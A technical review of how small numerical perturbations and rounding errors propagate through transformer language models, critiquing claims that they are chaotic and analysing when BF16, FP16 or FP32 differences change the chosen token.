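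In every layer, the largest singular value of this block was above 1. The average squared singular value was also above 1, except in the first few layers, and both measures increased towards the end of the network. Jaca and colleagues call the second measure an average stretching factor, but it averages squares, so a value of 4 means a typical perturbation doubles in size. A simple formula based only on the sizes of the weights and activations came close to the measured averages. It was least accurate in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens pulled the average up.

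**Attention.** For one attention head, the output is Y = A·X·W_V·W_O, where X holds the states of all N tokens and A holds the attention weights. A perturbation δX changes the output by

δY = (δA)·X·W_V·W_O + A·(δX)·W_V·W_O.

In the term with δX, the attention weights stay fixed. They add up to 1 for each position, so they only average the changes in the tokens. Any stretching comes from the matrices W_V and W_O. The term with δA describes how the perturbation redirects attention, and its strength depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The largest singular value of the softmax step reaches its maximum of 0.5 when attention is split equally between two positions. At a split of 99% to 1%, it is 0.02. In the model, attention stayed spread out enough for this term to matter in every layer.

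For a text of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobian of attention, J, would have about 2.4 trillion entries, too many to store. Jaca and colleagues estimated its largest singular value by starting with a random perturbation of the whole text. They applied J and then its transpose to the perturbation, rescaled the result to length 1, and repeated this 50 times, which gradually turned the perturbation towards the direction that J stretches most. The largest singular value was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

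Budzinskiy and colleagues, by contrast, prove bounds on the sensitivity of attention that do not depend on the length of the text. The two results need not conflict, because the growth can come from adding up changes across positions. If every later token attends to the first one, a change in the first token moves all N positions. The Euclidean norm of the combined change then grows with √N, even though no single position moves further as the text gets longer.

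**Normalization.** Without its learned weights, RMSNorm divides the state x by S = ‖x‖/√D, where D is the number of entries. Its Jacobian is

J = (1/S)·( I − x·xᵀ/‖x‖² ).

The expression in brackets removes the radial part of a perturbation, which points along x and changes only its length. For example, x = (3, 4) has length 5, so S is 3.54. Adding (0.03, 0.04) lengthens x without turning it, so the normalized output stays the same. Adding (−0.04, 0.03), which is perpendicular to x, changes the output by a vector of length 0.05/3.54 = 0.014.

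Jaca and colleagues describe normalization as counteracting the stretching in attention and the feed-forward block, which is right when S is above 1. If the entries of x are small and S is 0.1, normalization makes the perpendicular part of a perturbation ten times as large. In relative terms, though, normalization does little harm. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that RMSNorm never increases a perturbation's size relative to the vector when all its learned weights are equal.

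Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, prove a related result for looped models, which apply the same attention layer again and again and normalize the whole state after each round. If every token's state has length at least R before normalization, the largest singular value of a round is at most

(γ/R)·( 1 + η·‖J_attention‖ ),

where γ is the largest learned normalization weight in absolute value and η is the step size. Doubling R halves the bound. The looped models that performed best had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero, so small differences neither grew nor died out quickly. Most language models normalize only the copy of the hidden state that enters each block, and the hidden state itself continues unnormalized, so this bound does not carry over to them directly.

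**Residual connection.** Adding a block's output to its input gives the Jacobian I + J_F, where J_F is the Jacobian of the normalization and the block together. The identity matrix I carries the original perturbation forward unchanged, including the radial part that normalization removes before the block. The length of the total perturbation depends on the angle between the original perturbation and the block's response. If the original has length 1 and the response has length 0.5, the sum has length 1.5 when they point the same way, about 1.12 when they are perpendicular, and 0.5 when they point in opposite directions.

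The separate measurements therefore don't show whether a complete layer magnifies a perturbation. If normalization divides the perpendicular part of a perturbation by S = 40 and the feed-forward block then stretches it by a factor of 20, that part ends up half its original size. The residual connection then adds the result to the original perturbation.

### From the first layer to the last

To measure the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues made small changes to one token's state and followed them through the complete layers. These changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. They suggest that the model mixes information from the context in the middle layers and settles on a next token in the last ones. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it.

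In the middle layers, the size of the perturbation was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the initial change therefore almost exactly doubled the change in these layers, as the Jacobian predicts, and there was no sudden jump within this range.

When the initial change was very small, the perturbation was no longer proportional to it and levelled off at about 0.0005. Jaca and colleagues ran the model in FP16, and most of the activations lay between 0.5 and 1, where FP16 numbers are 0.00049 apart. At that scale, rounding affects the size of the perturbation more than the derivative does.

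Islam and colleagues also tracked perturbations through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With an input change of 0.1, perturbations along directions with larger singular values grew more, as the Jacobian predicts. With a change of 10⁻¹⁰, rounding errors dominated, and perturbations in very different directions grew by similar amounts.

### The edge of chaos in untrained networks

Interest in how signals grow with depth is older than large language models. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, traces it to work on random recurrent networks in 1988 and to theories of deep networks from 2016 and 2017. Poole and colleagues, and then Schoenholz and colleagues, studied very wide networks with random weights. In such a network, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by

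χ₁ = σ_w²·E[ φ′(√Q*·G)² ].

Here σ_w² sets the variance of the random weights, φ is the nonlinear function the network applies to each number, Q* is the mean square the signals settle to, G is a standard normal random number, and E is the average over G. If φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the average is one half and χ₁ = σ_w²/2.

Different inputs become more alike from layer to layer when χ₁ is below 1 (order), and similar inputs drift apart when it is above 1 (chaos). Even values close to 1 have a large effect in a deep network. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 1.1 multiplies the squared distance by about 14,000, while χ₁ = 0.9 reduces it to 0.00003 of its original size. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that very deep networks can learn only if their starting weights put them near the boundary between the two, the "edge of chaos". Later in 2017, Yang and Schoenholz found that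 residual connections make signals grow or fade much more slowly than exponentially, which makes the transition less sharp.

The theory helped engineers choose starting weights, but it describes networks before training. "Chaos" here also refers to the passage through a stack of random layers. A language model has a finite number of layers with learned weights, so their behaviour has to be measured.

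### How training changes the layers

Farid measured how magnification changes during training in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). For each layer, he took the logarithm of the largest singular value and subtracted the logarithm of the growth in the hidden state's length. In Pythia-70M, the average over the six layers rose from 0.75 before training to 2.32 at the end, so the direction a layer stretches most went from growing about 2.1 times as much as the hidden state to about 10 times as much. In Pythia-160M, the average over the twelve layers rose from 0.59 to 2.17.

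The network as a whole changed much less. For all layers together, the logarithm of the largest singular value, divided by the number of layers, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in Pythia-70M and from 0.45 to 0.58 in Pythia-160M. Most of the change in Pythia-70M came in the first 3% of training, but the individual layers were still becoming more expansive at the last checkpoint.

The two trends are compatible because the layers stretch differences in different directions. Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate of a difference by 10 and the second by 0.1. Two such layers multiply the first coordinate by 100. If the second layer instead multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10, both coordinates return to their original size.

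Farid measures coherence as the logarithm of the whole network's largest stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretch. It is 1 for the pair that stretches the same coordinate and 0 for the pair that cancels. Pythia-70M had a coherence of 0.67 before training and 0.36 at the end, while Pythia-160M started at 0.52 and ended at 0.22. After training, the six layers of Pythia-70M together stretched a perturbation by a factor of about a thousand at most, compared with the roughly hundred million that perfect alignment would have produced. These results come from only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and both models are tiny by current standards.

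Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They computed exact Jacobians for every layer on 1,000 text samples, and they too found little alignment between neighbouring layers. Each layer produced its largest changes in certain directions, and the next layer stretched certain directions most. These two sets of directions overlapped about as much as random ones would. In OLMo this was largely true before training as well, so training is not the only source of the misalignment.

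The condition number here is a layer's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In Llama it was about a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and up to a million again near the end. It measures how unevenly a layer scales different directions, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that errors grow. For example, a layer that multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.000001 has a condition number of a million but doesn't magnify errors in either direction.

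Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how many directions matter across the whole network. Fernando and Guitchounts measure this with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Seven equal singular values with all the others at zero give an effective rank of 7. Out of 4,096 directions in Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. In OLMo, it was about 326 with random weights and 42 at the end of training, so training caused much of the drop there.

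A random perturbation entering the first layer has only about 4% of its length in any given set of seven directions. The other directions still affect the output, but much less. This helps keep the output accurate when errors arise early. Errors that arise in the last layers pass through fewer Jacobians, so the narrowing affects them less.

Eigenvalues are a common test of stability, but they do not always reveal growth. The only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) is 1, which suggests that nothing grows, yet the matrix turns (0, 1) into (10, 1), a vector about ten times as long. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed this kind of growth from Llama's Jacobians while keeping the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The concentration on a few directions therefore depends largely on something the eigenvalues do not measure.

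Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian for a single token without context, which limits how far their figures apply to ordinary text. A lone token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the δA term in the attention formula is zero. The figures therefore leave out how a perturbation redirects attention among tokens, which Jaca and colleagues identify as the nonlinear source of growth in the attention block.

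### Images designed to increase numerical error

Random rounding errors rarely point in the most sensitive directions, but someone with access to a model's weights can search for inputs that do more damage. Wong and colleagues tested this on four multimodal models that answer questions about images. They made barely visible changes to images to make the numbers inside the model larger, because larger numbers have larger rounding errors.

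Performance fell by about 13% on average across captioning and question-answering tests. The largest drop was 59%, when Idefics3-8B's captioning score on one dataset fell from 0.664 to 0.273. Random noise of the same maximum strength reduced that score only to 0.649. The effect varied widely between models and tasks. LLaVA-v1.5-7B did as well as before on two of the three question-answering tests.

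The difference between FP16 and FP32 results grew as Wong and colleagues optimized the images, so their changes increased rounding error, but rounding does not explain most of the lost performance. On images optimized for FP16, LLaVA's caption score was 0.912 in FP16 and 0.906 in FP32, compared with 1.25 for unaltered images in either format. FP32 makes each rounding error about 8,000 times smaller, so most of the loss should have disappeared if rounding had caused it. In terms of the error bound, the loss came mainly from a large L, the sensitivity of the function itself, which extra digits cannot reduce.

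## Perturbations near the limit of numerical precision

A Jacobian describes how a function responds to arbitrarily small changes, but a computer can't represent them. The smallest disappear when the machine stores the input. Slightly larger ones survive, but rounding errors then move the output further than the change does. Islam and colleagues studied changes of these sizes in April 2026 and concluded that language models are chaotic at this scale. Their measurements show convincingly that rounding errors dominate there, but the evidence for chaos is much weaker, because the most dramatic figures come from dividing ordinary rounding errors by a very small number.

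### Three ranges of perturbation size

The main measure in the paper is the effective directional condition number,

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

Here x is the embedded prompt, and ε is the distance it moves in direction v. In exact arithmetic, D approaches the directional condition number ‖Jv‖ as ε shrinks, but on a real machine it doesn't. Islam and colleagues deliberately keep ε finite to describe the program that actually runs rather than an ideal function.

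They computed D for Llama-3.1-8B in FP32 along five singular directions, from the one the model stretches most to the one it stretches least. As ε shrinks, the model passes through three ranges of behavior.

| Range | What happens to the final hidden state | D(ε, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-dominated (largest ε) | It moves roughly as the Jacobian predicts | Depends on the direction |
| Chaotic | Rounding errors cause most of its movement | Very large, and similar in all directions |
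| Constant (smallest ε) | Every bit stays the same | Zero |

A function that triples its input also has all three ranges if its result is rounded to two decimals. At x = 0.5016 the exact result is 1.5048, which rounds to 1.50. Adding 0.1 to x raises the rounded result by 0.30, so D is 3, the correct slope. Adding 0.0001 instead raises the exact result to 1.5051, which rounds to 1.51, so D is 0.01/0.0001 = 100. Adding 0.00001 leaves the rounded result at 1.50, so D is 0. Tripling a number is not chaotic, so finding these three ranges in a language model does not show that the model is chaotic.

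### Plateaus and jumps

To find out how common such behaviour is, Islam and colleagues moved embedded prompts in tiny steps along a direction to which the model is sensitive. After each step, they measured how far the final hidden state had moved and divided this by the length of the step to get a slope. They also recorded the largest drift, which is the farthest the hidden state got from its starting value.

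Llama-3.1-8B ran on two graphics cards with 100 prompts each from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench, which contains requests for harmful content. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, needed too much memory for these cards in FP32, so it ran on a CPU with 10 prompts per dataset.

| Model and dataset | Mean slope | Median slope | Largest drift | Mean top-two margin |
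|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AdvBench | 3.78 × 10⁶ | 0 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.62 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 8.84 × 10⁶ | 0 | 1.46 × 10⁻² | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 6.76 × 10⁵ | 0 | 2.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 2.63 × 10⁵ | 0 | 3.43 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 |

A median of zero means that most steps left the hidden state unchanged to the last bit. The means are large because the hidden state jumped at a few steps. In a closer look, with steps far smaller than the spacing of FP32 numbers in the embedding, the total change formed a staircase with long flat stretches between jumps. Flat stretches are unavoidable at this scale because the program repeats the same calculation when a step is too small to change any stored input number.

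The means also need careful reading, because a very short sweep can produce an enormous mean slope. With equal steps, the mean slope is the total distance the hidden state travels divided by the length of the sweep. For example, if a sweep has 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹², and the hidden state jumps by 10⁻⁴ at ten of them and doesn't change at the rest, each jump has a slope of 10⁸. The mean slope is then 10⁶ and the median is 0, much like the Llama results, although the hidden state travels a total distance of only 0.001.

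The paper does not give the step length for these sweeps, but its reported values imply an upper limit. The hidden state never moves farther from its starting value than the largest drift, so no jump can exceed twice that drift. For Llama on AdvBench, the largest possible jump is therefore 2.04 × 10⁻⁴. Given the mean slope of 3.78 million, the steps must have been shorter than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ if they were equal in length.

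The drift itself is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the step length. In a vector of 4,096 entries, all between 1 and 2, changing every entry by one FP32 spacing moves the vector by 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. If Llama's final hidden state has entries of about this size, a drift of 10⁻⁴ is roughly 13 spacings per entry, which is unremarkable after 32 layers of sums with thousands of terms.

Such a drift is also very small compared with the logit margin between the top two tokens. The margin between tokens a and b is (w_a − w_b)·h, where w_a and w_b are their rows in the output matrix and h is the final hidden state. A drift of 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ could close Llama's average AdvBench margin of 0.62 only if the two rows differed by a vector of length at least 6,000. Rows that far apart would typically produce logits thousands apart, which doesn't happen. Individual prompts can have much smaller margins than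 the average, though.

Llama's drift was about 140 times as large on TruthfulQA as on AdvBench. Llama's TruthfulQA test was also the only one in which the margin varied noticeably, with a minimum of 0.50 and a mean of 0.54. The table combines 100 prompts, so it does not show whether one unusual prompt was responsible.

Islam and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS is the more stable model, with larger constant regions and higher margins, and suggest that its normalization may be the reason. The evidence is thin. On AdvBench, the two models had practically the same margin, and GPT-OSS had the larger drift. The comparison also used only 20 prompts for GPT-OSS and two different kinds of processor. The AdvBench tests were meant to reveal a difference between harmful and ordinary prompts, but there was no consistent one. The mean slope was higher on AdvBench for GPT-OSS and higher on TruthfulQA for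 Llama.

### The smallest change that alters the output

For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues looked for the largest step that leaves every bit of Llama's final hidden state unchanged. They increased the step until a bit changed, then narrowed the limit to two neighbouring FP32 numbers. They repeated the search along all 4,096 singular directions. The average limit was 9.0 × 10⁻¹¹, with a standard deviation of 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and occasional values around 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit was about the same for the direction the model stretches by a factor of 615 as for directions it shrinks almost to zero.

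They take this to mean that instability occurs throughout the embedding space. However, the search only detects whether any bit changes, so it treats a change in the last digit of one entry the same as a completely different hidden state.

Rounding in the stored input probably explains why the limit hardly depends on the direction. A direction of length 1 that is spread evenly over 4,096 entries has entries of 1/64, so a step of 10⁻¹⁰ changes each input number by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹². Near 0.01, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so an input number of that size stays the same. Only numbers below about 0.00003 are spaced closely enough for the step to change them. Steps along most singular directions would therefore start to change the stored input at similar sizes, however much the model stretches them afterwards.

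A second search covered 1,000 angles in the plane of the two most stretched directions. The limits traced an irregular polygon rather than the ellipse that would be expected if stretching determined them. This again suggests that they come from rounding.

Some of the ranges stated in the paper don't match its numbers. The paper states that the limits in this plane span four orders of magnitude, but they run from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of four. It also states in different places that the singular values span five or six orders of magnitude, but 615 and 3 × 10⁻⁹ are eleven orders apart. This wider range strengthens the finding that the limit does not depend on the singular value.

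A more important discrepancy is that the paper describes perturbations of about 10⁻¹⁴ as growing a millionfold or vanishing. A perturbation of that size is more than a thousand times smaller than the smallest limit in the plane search, so in FP32 it should have no effect on this prompt.

### A near-tie made on purpose

The top token normally leads clearly on the France prompt, so Islam and colleagues shifted the embedding until the top two tokens were nearly tied. They then tested a 201 × 201 grid of points around the shifted embedding, extending 10⁻⁸ in each direction in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. At each point they recorded which of the two tokens had the higher logit.

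In the plane of the two most stretched directions, 16.1% of pairs of neighbouring points had different winning tokens, and the grid split into 861 separate regions. In a plane that combined the most and least stretched directions, the figures were 15.4% and 779. A straight line across the grid crossed about 50 boundaries, whereas a smooth division between the tokens would typically produce one.

The pattern is irregular but not completely random. If a coin toss had decided the winner at each point, about half of all neighbouring points would have different winners. The 40,401 points form 861 regions, which contain 47 points on average.

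Much of the fragmentation comes from the grid's small scale. Moving 10⁻⁸ along the most stretched direction should shift the final hidden state by about 6 × 10⁻⁶. If rounding jumps on this prompt are around 10⁻⁴, as in the AdvBench tests, they are about sixteen times as large as that shift and would hide even a smooth boundary. On a grid a thousand times as wide, the corresponding movement of 10⁻⁵ would shift the hidden state by about 0.006, and rounding should blur only a narrow strip along the boundary.

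Islam and colleagues describe the pattern as fractal, meaning that it has detail at every scale, and say that it pervades the embedding space. They report only one scale, around one tie that they constructed. Their experiment shows that rounding can determine the outcome of a near-tie in any direction, but it does not measure how often a model comes this close to a tie when it writes ordinary text.

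### Dividing by a very small step

The tripling example has a general form. A computed result equals the exact result plus a rounding error. If the rounding error changes by a distance r between x and x + εv, then for small ε

D(ε, v) ≤ ‖Jv‖ + r/ε, approximately.

‖Jv‖ is a property of the model, while r/ε depends on the step size the experimenter chooses. For the most stretched direction, ‖Jv‖ is 615. With a fixed rounding jump of r = 10⁻⁴, the rounding term r/ε is 10 at ε = 10⁻⁵, 1,000 at ε = 10⁻⁷ and 1,000,000 at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The paper reports condition numbers above 10⁶, and the rounding term alone reaches 10⁶ at the smallest of these steps without any exponential growth.

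Finite differences estimate a derivative by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. Numerical analysts have long known that a step that is too large gives a poor estimate because the function curves, while a step that is too small magnifies the rounding error. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, plotted both effects for Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP64 by comparing finite differences with exact derivatives in eight random directions. The test used a loop that feeds the model's output back to it as a vector.

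As the step h shrank from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, the error fell in proportion to h², as theory predicts for the two-sided differences used in this test. When h was below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, rounding error dominated and the total error grew in proportion to 1/h. The most accurate finite difference was within a few billionths of the exact derivative. Islam and colleagues observed this behaviour in Llama, but Jones treats it as a limit of the measuring method, not a property of the model.

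The formula also suggests that the chaotic range should end roughly where its two terms are equal, at ε = r/‖Jv‖. With r = 10⁻⁴, this is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for the most stretched direction and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the 50th most stretched, which the model stretches by a factor of 31. For the least stretched direction it is about 33,000, so no small perturbation along it would produce a change larger than the rounding error.

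Changing the number format moved these boundaries, as expected. When Islam and colleagues repeated the measurements, rounding error began to dominate at larger values of ε in BF16 and at much smaller ones in FP64. They correctly take this as evidence that the ranges are not peculiar to FP32. They also say that higher precision moves the boundaries "without eliminating chaos". But the remaining boundary need not indicate chaos, because any format with a limited number of digits has a step size below which r/ε dominates, even when the function only triples its input.

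Jones describes a test that can distinguish rounding noise from real growth. Researchers often estimate a Lyapunov exponent by starting two runs a small distance ε apart and measuring how fast they separate. If each run contains rounding noise of relative size σ, the estimate after one step is roughly the larger of the true exponent and ln(√2·σ/ε). With σ = 10⁻⁷, the noise term is about 5 at ε = 10⁻⁹ and about 7.3 at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The true exponent does not change with ε, so an estimate that keeps rising as ε shrinks reflects noise. The formula is a rule of thumb, but it explained false signs of chaos in some of Jones's early runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

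The same reasoning applies to a single pass through Llama. Islam and colleagues themselves describe sensitivity at small scales as "largely epsilon-driven", which fits rounding noise much better than a growth rate intrinsic to the model. Their paper seems to have received no published reply by early December 2026, and Jones does not include it in a list of earlier work on chaos-like sensitivity.

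### Averaging out the rounding noise

The paper contains further evidence against its own interpretation. Islam and colleagues found that they could remove most of the noise by adding random shifts n₁, n₂ and so on, each about 10⁻⁹ long, and averaging the resulting hidden states before taking the difference:

D_smooth = ‖ average of f(x + εv + nⱼ) − average of f(x + nⱼ) ‖ / ε.

The estimate for the most stretched direction on the France prompt was above 900 without averaging, while the true value is 615. Averaging over 10 shifts lowered the estimate to about 600. It settled there by 100 shifts and changed little with up to 4,000.

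The method works because the random shifts change which numbers the program rounds up and which it rounds down. If the resulting errors are independent, averaging over 100 shifts makes them about ten times smaller. The paper instead explains that the errors cancel out because they are nondeterministic, but a deterministic program would reproduce exactly the same error if it ran again on the same input.

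After averaging, the response is smooth and close to what the Jacobian predicts. The erratic jumps are therefore small noise added to a smooth function. If the function itself magnified differences a millionfold, averaging would not have brought the estimate back to 600.

Islam and colleagues present averaging as a way to reduce instability, but they tested it only on this estimate, not on generated text. Averaging over 100 shifts takes 200 runs of the model instead of two. Someone who only wants the derivative can compute it by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation and needs no small step. Jones used automatic differentiation as the standard for judging finite differences.

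Averaging cannot remove an error that is always in the same direction. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) examines this problem in a small GPT-2 model by comparing ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average.

In the feed-forward block, one matrix multiplication adds 3,072 products whose inputs are mostly positive. Ordinary rounding errors there tended to have the same sign and added up to a large drift. At the output matrix, where normalization centres the inputs around zero, the errors largely cancelled. The formula for D_smooth subtracts one average from another, which removes any drift that is the same in both, so the estimated slope can be right even if both averaged hidden states are slightly wrong.

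### Growth from layer to layer

In the layer-by-layer measurements with ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the gains became very large in Llama's later layers, whatever the direction of the perturbation. This might seem to be better evidence of exponential growth. Islam and colleagues describe an avalanche in which the early layers either erase a tiny difference or rapidly magnify it.

A single rounding can greatly amplify a tiny change. Suppose an entry between 1 and 2 lies just below the midpoint of two neighbouring FP32 numbers, and a change of 10⁻¹² pushes it past the midpoint. The stored value then changes by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 120,000 times the original change. The next rounding can't repeat this amplification, because the difference is now as large as the spacing between neighbouring FP32 numbers.

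In the next matrix multiplication, the altered entry contributes to thousands of sums, some of which now round differently. Soon, most entries of the hidden state can differ in their last digits. Each later layer then amplifies the difference moderately, within the limits set by its Jacobian, and adds new rounding errors. This process explains both the avalanche and why the direction of the initial perturbation stops mattering.

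Dividing by ε exaggerates the growth. A last-layer difference of 10⁻⁴ appears as a gain of a million when ε is 10⁻¹⁰, and as a gain of ten when ε is 10⁻⁵. Plotting the absolute difference makes the effect of rounding easier to see. In the FP16 measurements by Jaca and colleagues, the absolute difference levelled off for very small initial changes.

*TTrace* (2025) describes a tool for finding bugs in distributed training and distinguishing them from harmless rounding. It perturbs a model's input by about the size of one rounding error and tracks the relative difference through up to 128 layers. In a GPT model trained in BF16, the difference increased gradually and stayed within a small multiple of BF16's rounding error. Llama models showed a similar pattern, and the difference didn't grow exponentially in the coarser FP8 format either. Bugs caused errors around 100 times the size of a rounding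 error.

According to the mathematical analysis in *TTrace*, each layer of a newly initialized transformer whose hidden states have d entries very probably magnifies a small difference by at most 1 plus a term proportional to 1/√d. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and d is 4,096, the limit is about 1.016 per layer, or a factor of about 7 over 128 layers, compared with about 10³⁸ if the difference doubled at every layer.

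Stacking many layers therefore does not by itself make rounding errors explode. But the theorem applies only to models before training, and Farid's measurements of the Pythia models showed that training makes individual layers amplify differences more, so the theorem does not rule out faster growth in a trained model.

*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) compares 16-bit and FP32 runs of five trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, layer by layer. Both runs receive the same tokens at every step, so a changed word cannot add to the numerical difference. According to the paper, errors start in the hardware's arithmetic, accumulate across the layers and sometimes become large enough to change the top token. The paper uses FP32 as the stable reference, although Islam and colleagues report chaos in that format. The choice is reasonable because FP32's rounding is 65,536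 times as fine as BF16's.

"Rounding-dominated" would be a more accurate name for the range that Islam and colleagues call chaotic. They describe exponential amplification but do not estimate a growth rate. In a chaotic process, a difference also keeps growing until it is comparable to the whole range of states the process visits, but in three of the four tests of Llama and GPT-OSS, the final difference was no more than 0.00035. The range does resemble chaos in one respect, because nobody can predict the last digits of the output without repeating the calculation exactly.

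### The link to failures of multi-agent systems

Islam and colleagues note that groups of language-model agents working together often fail or give inconsistent results. They cite a 23% failure rate on collaborative tasks for AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, and a 31% rate of non-reproducible planning outputs for MetaGPT, a similar framework. They first hypothesize that numerical instability accounts for a significant fraction of these failures, but in the discussion they say that it explains the failure rates.

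None of their experiments involves more than one agent. They did not run AutoGen or MetaGPT, compare failure rates under different number formats, or check whether the failures disappear when the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Agents can fail for many other reasons, such as misunderstanding a task or losing track of earlier instructions.

Agents in these frameworks mainly exchange text, but the proposed mechanism assumes that they exchange embeddings, which would pass small numerical differences directly from one model to the next. A difference in the last digits of a hidden state can reach another agent through text only if it first changes a token.

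## When a numerical difference changes the chosen token

A numerical difference reaches the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit.

### The flip condition

Let a be the token with the highest logit and b the runner-up, with a margin of m = z_a − z_b. A different kernel, batch or number format changes the two logits by Δ_a and Δ_b. The runner-up wins if z_b + Δ_b > z_a + Δ_a, which rearranges to

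Δ_b − Δ_a > m.

Du and colleagues state that the top token changes if and only if some other token in the vocabulary gains more on it than the gap between their scores. This follows from simple algebra, so it holds whatever caused the scores to change.

Suppose the two highest logits are 18.30 and 18.22, a margin of 0.08. If the first falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.06, the second is now higher by 0.01, so the chosen token changes. If the first rises by 0.03 and the second falls by 0.06, the margin grows to 0.17. If both rise by 5, the margin stays the same. The chosen token cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin.

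Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, turns this condition into an expected rate. Suppose small margins are evenly spread, with a share ρ of all steps per unit of margin. A shift of size s towards the runner-up then flips every step whose margin is below s, which is a share ρ·s. About half of all shifts favour the leader and flip nothing, so

flip rate ≈ ρ · (average size of the shift) / 2.

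If ρ = 0.2 and the average shift is 0.05, the chosen token changes at 0.5% of steps. Over 100 tokens, that gives a 39% chance that at least one token changes. The formula assumes that shifts are small and unrelated to the margin, and it leaves out exact ties.

Small margins seem to be evenly spread. In one TinyLlama experiment of about 25,600 steps, Du and colleagues counted 73 steps with a margin below 0.02, 201 below 0.05, 378 below 0.1 and 1,010 below 0.25. The logits in this experiment evidently had finer spacing than BF16 allows. The counts grow almost in proportion to the threshold and imply a ρ of about 0.16.

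If the flip rate is proportional to the size of the shift, FP16 should cause an eighth as many flips as BF16, because its rounding is eight times finer. An answer of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the flip rate per token. When p is small, dividing it by eight gives approximately the eighth root of that probability. On 100 GSM8K problems, TinyLlama's BF16 answers matched its FP32 answers 42% of the time, which predicts 90% for FP16, and the measured figure was 90%. For Qwen2.5-3B, BF16 matched 23%, which predicts 83% for FP16, and the measured figure was 82%. The predictions are very close, but two models are a small test.

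Flips are still possible in FP32. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same matrices in FP32 on three types of GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. At least two of the GPUs gave different results in each of seven tests, but the differences were about ten thousand times smaller than BF16's rounding errors, so models that calculate in FP32 usually choose the same tokens on each GPU.

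### Exact ties in BF16

Between 16 and 32, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 18.30 and 18.22 both round to 18.25 and the two tokens tie. The program then breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the lower vocabulary index. FP16 numbers are 1/64 apart in this range, so the logits round to 18.297 and 18.219, and the token with the higher original logit is still chosen. Rounding the same logits to the two formats can therefore lead to different tokens. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes the same problem in search systems, where documents with different relevance scores end up tied.

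When the spacing is 0.125, two logits that differ by a smaller margin m round to the same number with probability 1 − m/0.125. If margins are evenly spread with density ρ, ties occur at a share ρ × 0.125/2 of steps, or 1% if ρ is 0.16. Across many combinations of model and text in BF16, Felicio found ties at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, with a range of 0.15% to 6.21%. At the median rate, a 100-token answer has about a 69% chance of containing at least one exact tie.

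A tie is harmless if the program repeats the same calculation, because the fixed rule picks the same token again. But if either logit moves by a single BF16 step, the tie is broken. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 and changed only how the program organised the work, by padding the prompt, running four prompts together or checking several guessed tokens in one pass. Of the 296 first divergences, 39.2% were at exact ties, compared with 1.5% of all positions. The median margin was 0.125, a single step, at a divergence and 3.12 over all positions. The largest margin at a divergence was 0.375.

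### BF16 against FP16 in six models

One copy of a model may run in BF16 and another in FP16 because their software has different defaults. Du and colleagues measured how much this changes greedy answers in six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly used NVIDIA's A10G GPU, ran one prompt at a time and allowed up to 256 tokens per answer. Generation was deterministic within each format, so the differences between answers came from the format.

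The table gives the share of 100 GSM8K problems for which the two formats produced exactly the same tokens. The last column shows the effect of a repair that recomputes the logits in FP32 when the top two are nearly tied.

| Model | Identical answers | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 41% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 21% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34% | 44% |
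| Mistral-7B | 51% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |

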